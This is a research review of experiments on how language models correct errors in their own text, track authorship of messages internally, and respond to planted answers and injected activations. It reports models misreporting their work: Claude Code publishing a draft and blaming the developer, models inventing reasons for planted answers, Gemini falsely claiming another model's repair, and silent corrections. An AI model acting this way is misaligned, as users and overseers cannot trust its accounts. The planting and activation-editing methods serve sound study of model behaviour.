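Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to turn a base model into an assistant. People who write example answers polish them, and raters prefer answers without false starts, so the training data contains few replies that make a mistake and then correct it. To check this, Tsui counted words and phrases that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on". In five datasets of ordinary assistant replies, the median reply contained none, and the reply at the 95th percentile contained one. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

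If models can correct themselves but rarely start to, adding the first word of a correction to their turn should be enough to prompt one. Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by an average of 89.3% without further training. "But" and "However" also worked, though less well. Qwen3-32B can run with its thinking mode on or off, which allows a comparison within the same network. It recovered from 4.5% of its errors with thinking off, 79.3% when Tsui added "Wait", and 89.4% with thinking on.

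Further training can have a similar effect. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples that included corrections, which reduced its blind spot by 76%. On school maths, its accuracy rose from 2% to 36% when the error was in its own turn, but fell from 65% to 56% when the error was in the user's message. A small part of the narrower gap therefore reflects worse performance on users' errors. More than 98% of the examples had nothing to do with maths, which suggests that the model learned a general habit of rechecking rather than better arithmetic.

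Models with reasoning training have a small blind spot or even a negative one. Many learned through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right answer. A reply in which the model makes a mistake and corrects it earns the same reward as a flawless one, so the training no longer favours text without visible mistakes. Other models learn to correct themselves from text written by reasoning models. DeepSeek trained a version of Llama-3.3-70B on text from its reasoning model R1, and it did slightly better with school maths errors in its own turn (92%) than in the user's message (89%).

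### Planted mistakes and natural ones

Learning to correct planted mistakes doesn't guarantee that a model will correct its own. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the worked solutions, they replaced between one and four steps with wrong ones, following each with "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. The models learned to predict the admission and the correction, but not the error.

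The researchers then gave each model partly finished solutions that ended in an error. Some errors were planted by the same generator that produced the training examples. Others were natural errors made by a twin of the model, trained only on correct solutions, and so resembled the model's own mistakes. Qwen2.5-Math flagged 94% of the planted Sudoku errors but only 8% of the natural ones. In multiplication, Gemma 3 flagged 83% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones.

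Both kinds of error appeared within the model's own solution, so the role label can't explain the difference. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain it well either, since for multiplication the generator could reproduce at least 95% of the natural errors exactly. Wu and colleagues argue that natural errors depend on the context in a way that random ones don't. A model makes a particular error because it assigns a high probability to the wrong step at that point in that problem, and it will probably accept the same step when it checks its work.

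Noticing a mistake often did not lead to correcting it. In multiplication, Qwen2.5-Math flagged 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40%. When it failed to correct an error, it repeated the original wrong step a quarter of the time.

This result casts some doubt on the benefits of Tsui's extra training, which Tsui measured on errors the model had not made itself. It also helps explain why reinforcement learning works better, since a model that practises on its own attempts encounters the mistakes it tends to make. But Wu and colleagues studied only very small models and two narrow tasks, and did not test reinforcement learning for comparison.

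### The same claim under another label

In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (June 2026), Chen, Su and colleagues instead left the wrong claim in the model's own text and showed the model a second copy under another label. They tested nine models on arithmetic and logic puzzles, in 12 combinations of model and task with 30 problems each.

The models wrote their reasoning in blocks marked as thoughts. The researchers inserted a false thought, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and let the model continue for two turns. They kept only problems where the model had not corrected the error by then. They then told the model to check its reasoning and correct any wrong intermediate result before giving the final answer.

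In the baseline, the model received only this instruction. In the other conditions, an exact copy of the claim came just before it, as a message from the user, the output of a calculator tool, or an entry in a block labelled "memory" within a system message. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the nine models, then judged whether each reply, including its own, explicitly identified the claim as wrong. These are seven of the 12 combinations:

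| Model and task | Only in the model's thoughts | Copy from the user | Copy from a tool | Copy in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning), maths | 53% | 50% | 53% | 83% |
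| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning), maths | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one label produced a statistically significant increase, and nine remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The largest increases in these 10 ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20B already rejected 77% of the claims in its own thoughts. Its best result under a new label was five more replies out of 30, which could be chance. DeepSeek-R1 rejected the claim every time in a smaller test, with or without a copy.

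The researchers also tried starting the user's message with "Wait". The version without it did at least as well in 10 of the 12 combinations. So "Wait" added little in the user's message, though it had helped a lot in the model's own turn.

The researchers kept only problems where the model had initially failed to correct the claim, so the percentages don't measure how often models overlook errors in ordinary use. The models also didn't have to find a suspicious step themselves in the relabelled conditions, because the copy singled it out.

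### Boundary, role or name

A copy makes the claim more prominent, whatever its label. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a ladder of controls with Qwen2.5-72B on the maths problems, starting with no copy and adding one feature after another. They also varied the name of the block in the system message, and repeated the claim among the model's own thoughts:

| How the claim appears again | Explicit rejections |
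|---|---|
| Not repeated | 17% |
| Repeated in the model's thoughts | 23% |
| In square brackets | 33% |
| After the word "NOTE" | 37% |
| Between plain tags, with no role | 40% |
| System message, block with a nonsense name | 30% |
| System message, block named "note" | 50% |
| System message, block named "context" or "reference" | 53% |
| System message, block named "retrieved" | 63% |
| System message, block named "memory" | 70% |

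Repetition alone made little difference, and a boundary around the claim added 17 to 23 points to the baseline. Chen and colleagues attribute the next 30 points, from plain tags to the memory block, to the role label. But that step both moves the claim into a system message and gives it a meaningful name. With a nonsense name, the system message did no better than square brackets. For this model, the label's effect seems to come from the word that describes the text, not the system role.

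Chen and colleagues propose that models can check the claim but have trouble treating a piece of their own reasoning as something separate that they can name and reject. A label such as "memory" gives the model a way to refer to the claim, so it can write that the memory states a certain result and that the result is wrong. General warnings don't provide such a label. When the researchers told Qwen2.5-72B that its previous thoughts might contain errors, it explicitly rejected the claim in 3% of cases, and a warning about its intermediate arithmetic reduced this to zero.

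### Silent corrections

A model can correct an error without mentioning it. In Chen and colleagues' baseline, Qwen2.5-72B gave the right final answer in 77% of cases but explicitly rejected the false claim in only 17%. Llama-3.3-70B gave the right final answer in 70% and never explicitly rejected the claim. The models had recalculated the result without mentioning the wrong step.

Relabelling the claim changed what the models said about it much more than it changed their final answers. When the claim was in memory, Llama explicitly rejected it in 87% of cases but gave the right final answer in only 57%. When the claim came from a calculator, Llama explicitly rejected it in only 3% of cases but gave the right final answer in 87%. None of the changes in final accuracy were statistically significant, so the label did not clearly help or harm the answers.

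In these silent corrections, Qwen and Llama often dropped the false claim without defending it, whereas GPT-4 defended its claim with a false factorization of 9677. Anyone who counts only explicit corrections will mistake these cases for stubbornness. The silence is still a problem for users who have already acted on the earlier number, because they get no warning that it was wrong.

Tsui's measure doesn't have this flaw, because it counts a silent correction as a success. In Tsui's test, Llama-3.3-70B still recovered from only 28% of the school maths errors in its own turn. Chen and colleagues found 70%. The problems and errors differed, but the instruction to audit probably explains much of the gap.

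Models don't always correct errors in their own reasoning. In another test, Chen and colleagues used a neutral prompt and problems that Qwen2.5-72B could solve correctly. When a false claim appeared in the model's own reasoning, the model adopted it in its final answer in 83% of cases. When the claim came from the user, a tool or memory, the rate was at most 3%, no higher than without any false claim. Adding an instruction to treat the memory as true and not check it raised the rate for claims from memory to 70%.

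The low rates for outside claims seem to conflict with the experiments by Nam and colleagues, where a user's wrong suggestion did more damage than an assistant's wrong answer. But the users in those experiments gave the error as their answer to the whole question, and many of the questions were hard for the models. Here, the outside claim was one intermediate result in a problem the model had already solved.

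### Review in a fresh session

The simplest way to present an entire piece of work by a model as the user's is to paste it into a new conversation, without the discussion that led to it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of the model's own work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. The model reviewed them once in the original session, twice in the original session, in a new session that included the original request, or in a new session with only the work.

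| Review | Reported problems that were planted errors | Planted errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session, one review | 26% | 28% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | 21% | 23% | 21.7% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 27% | 22% | 23.8% |
| Fresh session, work only | 32% | 27% | 28.6% |

F1 combines the other two columns and is high only when both are high. The fresh session with only the work scored clearly higher than a second review in the same session. It also scored higher than a single review in the same session, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.26) and came only from reporting fewer other problems, since the fresh session didn't find more of the planted errors.

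An earlier version of the study made stronger claims, based on the first of three runs. Song withdrew them after comparing all three, and excluded one run because its records might not have been unedited model output. The model also wrote its same-session reviews in Korean and its fresh-session reviews in English, so even the clear difference between sessions may come partly from the change of language.

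The other experiments make the modest result less surprising. Every review included a request to look for errors, which may remove much of the blind spot. A second review in the same session also has the first review in its context, so the model may look for something new to report. This would explain why the share of false alarms rose. If so, the rise came from the earlier list of faults rather than from a bias toward the original work.

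### What one word implies about motive

The conditioning account easily explains why "Wait" works. People who interrupt themselves with this word often go on to correct something, so a model that predicts text will do the same. The motive account has to explain why one word almost cancels a drive to stand by earlier statements. Its defenders could reply that "Wait" is part of the model's own turn, so the model has already expressed doubt and can stay consistent with it by finding a mistake. But if the drive can reverse with the latest word, it predicts the same behavior as conditioning on the context and adds nothing to that explanation. Tsui also found that in two models "Wait" barely changed the internal signals that distinguish the model's text from the user's, so these models apparently corrected the text without first treating it as someone else's.

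Polished training examples offer a simpler explanation for the silent corrections than a wish to appear competent, since they teach models to give correct answers without discussing abandoned steps. Someone who wants to appear competent might quietly fix their own mistakes and openly point out other people's, which would explain why models reject a claim labelled as memory but say nothing about the same claim in their own thoughts. But if this were the motive, any label that moved the blame elsewhere should lead models to reject the error openly. Llama rejected a false result attributed to a calculator in only 3% of the maths problems, though it usually gave the right final answer. For Qwen, a system message with a nonsense name also attributed the error to another source, but it helped no more than square brackets did.

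A drive for consistency should also make a claim harder to reject once the model has built on it. Chen and colleagues tested this with Llama by waiting one more turn before they presented the copy. The memory label increased explicit rejections by 93 points, compared with 87 without the delay. There was no sign of growing commitment, though one turn is a short time for it to develop. In every relabelled condition, the model also rejected an identical copy of a claim that remained among its own thoughts. A drive for consistency should have discouraged this, unless the model failed to connect the two.

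## How models internally mark their own messages

A role label can change how a model rates a text or whether it corrects an error in it, but these changes don't show how the model tracks whose text it is. The model might look back at the role marker whenever the source matters, or it might store the source in its internal representation of the message.

In October 2026, Li and colleagues looked for such an internal mark in 25 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models came from 14 developers and had between 7 billion and 320 billion parameters. The researchers wrote 150 short, neutral texts, such as a description of a ledger page with three entries. None of the texts addressed anyone, named a role or gave an instruction. Each text opened a conversation as an assistant, user or system message and was always followed by the same user message.

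Each layer of the network computes an internal state for each token, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. The researchers compared where these points lay when the same text appeared in different roles.

### An offset for the assistant's role

Li and colleagues describe the state of a text in role r with a simple equation:

state(r) = content + a(r) × offset + remainder(r)

The content is the part of the state that depends on the text and is the same in every role. The offset, called the self-index, is a shift in a particular direction in the model's internal representations that marks a message as the model's own. The switch a(r) is 1 for the model's own messages and 0 for those from the user or the system, so only the model's own messages are shifted. The remainder is everything else, including any difference between the user's role and the system's.

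If the offset is large compared with the remainder, the user and system versions of a text should lie close together, with the assistant version further away. The researchers measured this with a ratio of distances:

distance ratio = D(user, system) ÷ average of D(assistant, user) and D(assistant, system)

If the user and system versions are 2 units apart and the assistant version is 8 units from each, the ratio is 0.25. A layer carried the index if the user and system versions were the closest pair in at least 80% of the 75 test texts. A model had a self-index if at least one layer after the first third of the network met this standard, either on the message itself or at the point where the model starts its answer.

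Thirteen models had an internal offset that marks their own messages. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, it appeared in all 64 layers. The words "assistant", "user" and "system" are almost equally far apart when they enter this model, with a ratio of 0.98, but after the first layer the ratio for the message text is 0.26. The offset also points in a similar direction for texts with no wording in common, so it doesn't just reflect their content.

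The role labels still affected the other twelve models, but the assistant label typically changed their next-token predictions less than half as much as switching between the user and system labels did.

### Recognizing a message when asked

Li and colleagues then had the user ask who wrote the previous message: the model, the user or the system. They counted a model as recognizing its own messages if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for user or system messages. Seven models did so, and all seven had a self-index. If the two properties were unrelated, the chance of this overlap would be about 0.4%. This calculation assumes the models are independent, although some come from the same family.

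The table shows the seven models and two others, all in their reasoning modes:

| Model | Layers with the index on the message | "You" for its own messages | "You" for user or system messages (higher rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 25 of 36 | 97% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64 of 64 | 96% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 20 of 24 | 78% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 38 of 48 | 66% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18 of 45 | 46% | 3% |
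| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 32 of 32 | 35% | 12% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 64 of 64 | 17% | 5% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 40 of 40 | 9% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 64 | 0% | 0% |

A model can have the index without recognizing its own messages. GLM-4.6V-Flash had it in every layer but identified only 9% of its own messages as its own. Li and colleagues explain that later computation can use the offset or ignore it. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next seems to need written reasoning to use it. When it had to answer immediately, it gave the answer "you" a probability of 15% for its own messages and 14% for other messages.

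The counts make the groups look more distinct than they are. EXAONE counts as recognizing its own messages although it failed to claim 83% of them. Moonlight-16B-A3B had no index by the 80% standard, but would have had one with a standard of 70% of texts. It gave "you" a probability of 66% for its own messages and 59% for others, a gap just too small to count as recognition. So no model *clearly* recognized its messages without an index, but weaker forms of recognition and of the index may occur in more models.

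### Removing and installing the index

To find out whether models use the index, Li and colleagues edited it. They first compared the assistant and user versions of 75 texts and found, for each layer, the eight directions that captured most of the difference. They then took a new text and ran it as a user message, saving the states. Finally, they ran it as an assistant message and changed each state as follows:

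edited state = x + (yB − xB)Bᵀ

Here x is a token's state in the assistant message, y is the same token's state in the user message, and B contains the eight directions. The products xB and yB give the positions of the two states along these directions. The edit replaces xB with yB and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. The researchers applied it in every layer to the message and the question after it, but not to the role marker.

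Removing the index in this way reduced the rate of "you" for assistant messages to at most 7% in all six models tested, including Qwen3.8-27B both with and without reasoning. For gpt-oss-120B, the rate fell from 99% to about 3%.

The reverse edit, installing the index, gives a user message the positions of its assistant version. Models then claimed messages labeled as the user's in the transcript, though to very different degrees. The table shows how much of the original gap between assistant and user messages this edit closed. At 100%, the model would claim the user's message as often as it normally claimed its own.

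| Model | "You" for its own messages, unedited | "You" for user messages, unedited | Gap closed, 8 directions | Gap closed, 64 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 80% | 4% | 65% | 107% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 97% | 0% | 71% | 101% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 77% | 0% | 60% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 99% | 0% | 52% | 88% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 41% | 9% | 126% | 166% |
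| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 24% | 5% | 103% | 117% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 38% | 0% | 9% | 21% |

Edits along eight random directions changed the rate of "you" by at most 15 percentage points. The edited models still reported the last number in the message and solved an unrelated multiplication at least 93% of the time, so the edits had not simply damaged their ability to read or calculate. In GLM-5.3-Flash, the index seems to be necessary for a claim of authorship but far from sufficient. In most of the other models, it accounts for at least half of the difference between claiming a message and not claiming it.

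Models also confuse sources without any editing. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, a developer describes asking Claude to find errors in a draft article. Claude listed five typos, wrote that they were intentional and that the article should be deployed, and then published it. When the developer asked about this, Claude replied that the developer had given the instruction. It is unclear from the transcript whether an internal mark failed or something else went wrong.

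### How much comes from formatting

Chat templates often distinguish assistant messages from user messages by more than the role name. Some add an empty reasoning block or another tag to the assistant's earlier messages. The templates of all seven models that recognized their own messages do this.

To test how much this matters, Li and colleagues left out the empty block for Qwen3.8-27B and had it answer without reasoning. Only nine early layers still carried the index on the message, and the probability of "you" fell from 79% to 10%. With reasoning, the index remained in 51 layers and the model still claimed 63% of its messages. They also hid the extra tokens from later computation in the two gpt-oss models, which then claimed 61% and 94% of their messages. Replacing the index eliminated these claims too.

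Formatting therefore contributes to the mark but doesn't fully explain it. Two other models, phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B, had an index even though their templates add no formatting. However, neither model recognized its own messages when asked.

This complicates Li and colleagues' suggestion that Qwen3.8-27B may have acquired its index through training as an agent, which rewards keeping its own records apart from outside material. The older Qwen3.6-27B has the same architecture and no index, but its template also doesn't add the empty block. Without that block and without reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B fails the test for an index too.

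### A game in which authorship matters

To test whether a model uses the index for more than answering questions about authorship, Li and colleagues devised a game in which the model has to act on who said something without being asked who said it.

In the game, a setter picks a secret number and a guesser tries to find it. Before the first guess, the setter may reply only "Go ahead", and the guesser may reply only with a guess. In one message, the writer announces that they are the setter and have picked a number. The researchers presented this message as either the model's or the user's, and the user then told the model that it was its turn. The correct reply is "Go ahead" if the message was presented as the model's and a number if it was presented as the user's.

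Two of the models, MiMo and EXAONE, almost always acted as the setter whoever had made the announcement, so the researchers did not edit them. The others played correctly in a preliminary check. They then played with two versions of the instructions, the second of which added that the model should directly answer any question that wasn't a move in the game. The table shows how the edits changed the share of games in which the model acted as the setter, in percentage points:

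| Model | Index removed, first version | Index removed, second version | Index installed, first version | Index installed, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | −53 | −36 | +56 | +72 |
| gpt-oss-120B | not tested | −100 | not tested | +20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −8 | 0 | +52 | +66 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | −41 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0 | 0 | +5 | +25 |

Random edits changed these shares by at most 2 points. Of the 18 index edits, 13 moved the model towards the predicted role and five had no effect. Ownership can therefore be an internal variable that guides a model's behavior, not only a surface cue that it looks up when asked.

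The models also rely on cues other than the index. With reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B almost never claimed its own message after the index was gone, but in the second version of the game it still took the setter's role in nearly every case. It may have read the role marker, which the edits left in place.

### When the text really is the model's own

Li and colleagues wrote all the texts themselves, so their self-index marks a message's role in the conversation, not who generated it. A model can also leave a different kind of trace in text it wrote.

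G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of models' next-token predictions, which is low when a model is nearly certain what comes next. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had lower entropy when reading its own replies than when reading four other models' replies to the same prompts. Putting a reply in the assistant's turn lowered entropy further, whoever had written it. The base version did not have lower entropy on its own text. In another model, OLMo-3 32B, this effect first appeared after training on example conversations, and only for text in the assistant's turn. Later training extended it to text outside that turn.

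Part of the explanation may be that a model becomes more certain about the next token after text that is unsurprising to it, which also happens in base models. A model could therefore continue its own answer with unusual certainty even if it has no drive to protect that answer. Khullar and colleagues found that models are lenient towards their own code, and this effect might contribute to that leniency.

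Models vary in how well they can tell whether an unlabelled text is theirs. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) found that when Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was shown one-sentence summaries it had written, it gave an 85% to 88% probability that they were its own. *Know Thyself?* (2025), however, reports that models were close to chance at naming which of ten models had written a text.

Researchers can also change whether a model recognizes text as its own. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) identified a direction in the model's internal states that distinguished texts it correctly recognized as its own from texts it correctly attributed to people. At the most effective settings, adding this direction made the model claim it had written every text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing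 any of them. Removing the direction from those states lowered the share of texts the model claimed from about half to under 30%.

The model also justified answers that the edit had produced. In one example, it said that a typical chatbot reply was very likely its own. When the edit pushed it towards denial, it said the same reply was too formal and investigative to match its usual tone. The edit had caused the denial, so the model's stated reason could not fully explain it. But the edit was still active while the model wrote that reason, and may have shaped it too.

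### Recognizing a message is not defending it

The self-index could let a model tell its own statements apart from statements by others, but that doesn't favour either account of commitment. A model with a drive to stand by its own statements would need this information, and so would a model that only imitates human speakers.

Li and colleagues tested recognition on neutral descriptions that contained no errors and that nobody challenged. One of the models they tested, gpt-oss-20B, rejected most of the false claims in its own thoughts in Chen and colleagues' experiment. A model can apparently have a strong self-index and still correct itself, although the index for earlier messages may not apply to thoughts within a reply.

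If one of the twelve models without an index favoured its own answers, the cause would have to be something else, such as copying or a general tendency to fit the context. But a model can have an index in one kind of conversation and not in another. Gemma-4-31B had none when the text opened the conversation. When a user's request came first, as in an ordinary chat, an index appeared in 40 of its 60 layers at the start of its answer. So researchers would need to look for the index in the same conversations where they measured the commitment. They can't yet do this for closed models such as GPT-4o, whose internal states outsiders can't inspect.

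Li and colleagues' edits could also directly test whether the index affects how models defend errors. An experimenter could place a wrong answer in an earlier assistant message, remove the index and ask the model to check the answer. If the model then corrected the error as often as it corrects the same error from a user, the index would explain the difference. If removing the index changed nothing, the more likely cause would be the answer's position or its fit with the context.

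## Accepting or disowning answers the model did not write

The self-index follows the role label, so it marks an answer in the assistant's turn the same way whether the model wrote it or someone planted it there. But models disown some planted answers, so they must have other ways of judging whether a text is theirs. Under the motive account, a model should defend an answer only if it thinks the answer is its own, while under the conditioning account it may keep supporting the answer regardless of who it thinks wrote it.

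### Asking whether a word was intended

In the "bread" test from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the user shows Claude Opus 4.1 an ordinary sentence, such as one about a painting that hangs crookedly, and asks which word it brings to mind. A planted word appears as Claude's answer. When the user asks whether Claude meant that word or said it by accident, Claude usually says it was an accident.

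Claude could have worked out from the sentence what it would have said, and found the planted word an unlikely choice. Or it could have drawn on the internal states it computed before the word, which already contain a prediction of what comes next. To find out whether it used these states, Lindsey changed them and left the text alone. This required a pattern of numbers that represents a concept:

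pattern for "bread" = state just before the reply to "Tell me about bread" − average of that state for 100 other words

Lindsey added the pattern to the model's states for the sentence that comes before the planted word. Across 50 random pairs of sentence and word, Claude Opus 4.1 then said more often that it had meant the word, and it invented reasons why the word had come to mind.

Two controls strengthen this result. Adding the pattern for an unrelated concept did not have the same effect, so the model was not simply more accepting whenever something disturbed its states. Adding the matching pattern after the planted word, while the model read the question about it, did not work either, so the concept had to be present before the word appeared.

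In a separate check, the model could still copy the sentence correctly while the pattern was active, so the pattern had not overwritten the text. But copying takes little understanding. The pattern may have made a line about a painting seem related to bread, and the model could then have worked out anew that "bread" was a natural response. The experiment shows that earlier states influence the verdict, but not that the model looks up a stored intention.

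Lindsey suggests that the model checks how likely a word was, given its earlier states. Such a check is useful for predicting text in general, so it fits easily with the conditioning account. It would also explain why models readily accept planted errors of the kind they might have made themselves. If Claude had a drive to stand by everything under the assistant's label, it should have claimed the random word too. Its disowning the word is only weak evidence against such a drive, because the question offered "accident" as an answer and the model lost nothing by choosing it.

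### Noticing a change without knowing what it was

Another of Lindsey's experiments tests more directly what models can detect about their own states. The user tells the model that a researcher may inject a "thought" into its network, and asks whether it notices one and what it is about. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time.

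In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (March 2026) repeated this test with 821 concepts and two large open models. Depending on the layer where they injected the concept, Qwen3-235B reported an injected thought in 4% to 54% of its coherent replies but named the right one in only 1% to 14%. Llama 3.1 405B reported one in 4% to 32% and named the right one in 1% to 13%. Neither model reported an injected thought in any of the 80 trials without an injection.

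"Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. Qwen's other wrong guesses also tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concept. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened without detecting what it is.

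In one experiment, the researchers also replaced the model's earlier reply to the instructions, normally "Ok.", with the name of the concept they were about to inject, such as "Bread." This raised Qwen's rate of correctly naming the concept by up to 18 percentage points, but its rate of detecting an injection by at most 11. The model apparently detected a disturbance and then used the text to explain it. When the researchers planted the word but injected nothing, neither model reported an injected thought.

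Some reports of injected thoughts may come from a general tendency to answer yes. At one setting, an injection also led Qwen to say in 29% of cases that it felt as though it had hands. At the same setting, it reported injected thoughts more often, so this tendency doesn't explain all of the reports.

These findings seem to conflict with the "bread" test, where only the matching concept made the model accept the word. But in that test the model only had to judge whether a word already in the text fitted. Naming a concept from internal states alone is harder, much as generating an answer can be harder than checking one. The models also differed. The findings still give reason to distrust Claude's explanations of why it "meant" a word, since a model can notice a match or mismatch without knowing where it came from.

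Models' ability to notice injected thoughts seems to depend heavily on post-training. Macar, Yang and colleagues found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that it was strongest when trained models were playing the assistant. Lindsey found that base models claimed to notice injected thoughts at least as often when there were none as when there were. If disowning a planted word uses related mechanisms, assistant training may give models a way to reject text labeled as theirs, as well as habits that lead them to defend it.

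### Planted preferences

A model can easily disown an unrelated word planted as its answer. Wang and colleagues instead planted sensible answers that the model would not have given. They had GPT-5 write 1,527 questions about trivial preferences, such as wildflower gardens or lawns, with seven wordings of each. For each of eight models, they kept only the questions that the model answered the same way all seven times, which left between 346 and 673 questions per model.

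The researchers then planted an argument for the other option in the model's reasoning, at the start of its visible answer, or in a complete earlier turn. In the main experiment, the target model had written the argument in a separate session, where it was instructed to favour that option. The planted text was therefore close to the model's own style, although it argued for a position the model would not have taken.

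The researchers measured two things. A model resisted if its final answer moved away from the planted position, even if it only hedged. A model detected the planting if, when the researchers asked afterwards whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text, it answered "not me" rather than "me". It had to answer this question immediately, without reasoning. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.5 when the planted text opposed its preference:

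| Location of the planted text | Flagged as inserted | Flagged, but final answer followed it | Not flagged, but final answer moved away |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the visible answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| A complete earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Claude never flagged text it had produced in the conversation. But it also rarely flagged planted answers that were complete earlier turns, which matters because many experiments on commitment plant answers there. Four of the other models, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, flagged almost nothing and mostly went along with the planted preference.

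Flagging depended on the style of the planted text, while resistance depended on Claude's preferences. When another model rewrote the text in its own style, Claude's odds of flagging it rose almost fivefold, but how often Claude resisted did not reliably change. When Claude wrote the planted text itself, imitating five of its genuine answers, it flagged 6% of the planted reasoning and none of the rest. The more consistently Claude had chosen an option in the preliminary questions, the more often it resisted by returning to that option, but it was no more likely to flag the text.

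A model can return to its usual answer without recognizing that the planted answer came from elsewhere. On the conditioning account, the planted text makes one answer more likely, a strong preference from training makes the other more likely, and the model's response depends on which influence is stronger. A motive to protect its own statements would not explain why Claude dropped so many answers that it later claimed as its own.

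The experiment's design partly explains the higher detection rate for planted reasoning. Researchers could not write in Claude Opus 4.5's hidden reasoning, so they put the planted reasoning in a visible block marked as thinking, which the model rarely produces for casual questions. When Claude could reason about whether its text was genuine, it flagged up to 95% of the planted reasoning, and 97% of its explanations for those flags cited an unusual structure such as this block.

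Models also rarely mention tampering unprompted. In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant message in each conversation with text from elsewhere and asked 14 models to continue. Fewer than 1% of each model's replies mentioned tampering. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, the replacement was a passage about the software LangChain. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a 100% probability that someone had inserted the passage when asked directly, but when asked to continue, it returned to the original subject without mentioning the passage. A model's silence about a planted answer is therefore poor evidence that it accepts the answer.

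### Rejecting an answer while claiming it

Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 596 of the replies in which Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference after a planted answer. Some replies fell into more than one category. About 63% contained a phrase such as "actually" or "on reflection", 40% gave the usual answer without acknowledging the planted one, and 27% explicitly corrected the earlier text.

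In one case, the researchers planted a turn in which Claude favoured an open-plan workspace. When the user asked for a final answer, Claude chose a private nook and explained, "My first answer leaned toward what sounds good socially." Claude had not chosen the first answer, so this explanation was invented. Claude used it to abandon the answer, whereas the invented factors of 9677 supported an answer.

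Claude also rarely disowned planted answers that were plainly wrong. Wang and colleagues gave it 331 questions about ethics and how an AI should behave. In one planted turn, the assistant said it was immoral to wake a niece for school. Claude replied that waking her was acceptable and blamed its "first response" on absurd overthinking. Of 493 replies in which Claude moved away from the planted position, almost none attributed the text to someone else. When Claude objected explicitly, it called the question misleading or treated the planted answer as its own mistake.

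Claude can therefore claim an answer as its own and still give it up. This counts against a strong drive to defend whatever the model regards as its own, but less clearly against a drive to *appear* consistent. Someone who wanted to appear consistent might well excuse a change of mind by saying the first answer was too hasty. People in the training text also explain themselves when they change their minds, so the conditioning account predicts the excuses too. In the planted-turn condition, Claude may also have taken the user's request for "one final answer" as an invitation to reconsider.

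Claude also sometimes supported an answer that it later disowned. When the planted text opened its visible answer, Claude went along with the planted position in 28% of cases and then, when asked, said that someone had inserted part of its text. The planted text broke off in mid-sentence, so Claude first had to finish the argument. This looks as if Claude continued the text without accepting it as its own, as the conditioning account would predict. But Claude was asked about inserted text only after it had answered, and the question described the possibility of tampering, so it may have had no doubts while it was writing.

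### Claiming work that succeeded

Wang and colleagues also tested longer pieces of work by having six models try to fix real software problems. They then showed each model records of its own and other models' attempts, all under the assistant's label, and asked whether it had written them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 claimed successful attempts more readily than failed ones. In one case, Gemini claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding "I remember the whole thinking process."

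This resembles the self-serving bias in people, who tend to credit successes to themselves and blame failures on circumstances. But a model could also use quality as a clue to authorship. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model solves 70% of such problems, that the other possible author solves 50%, and that each is equally likely to have written a given attempt. Then:

p(own work | success) = 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.5) = 58%

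p(own work | failure) = 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.5) = 38%

A model that reasoned this way would claim successes more often even without a self-serving bias. Its inference would be sound only if it really was better than the other candidates. A weaker model should claim failures more often, so if it had accurate information about its weakness and still favored successes, that would suggest a self-serving bias.

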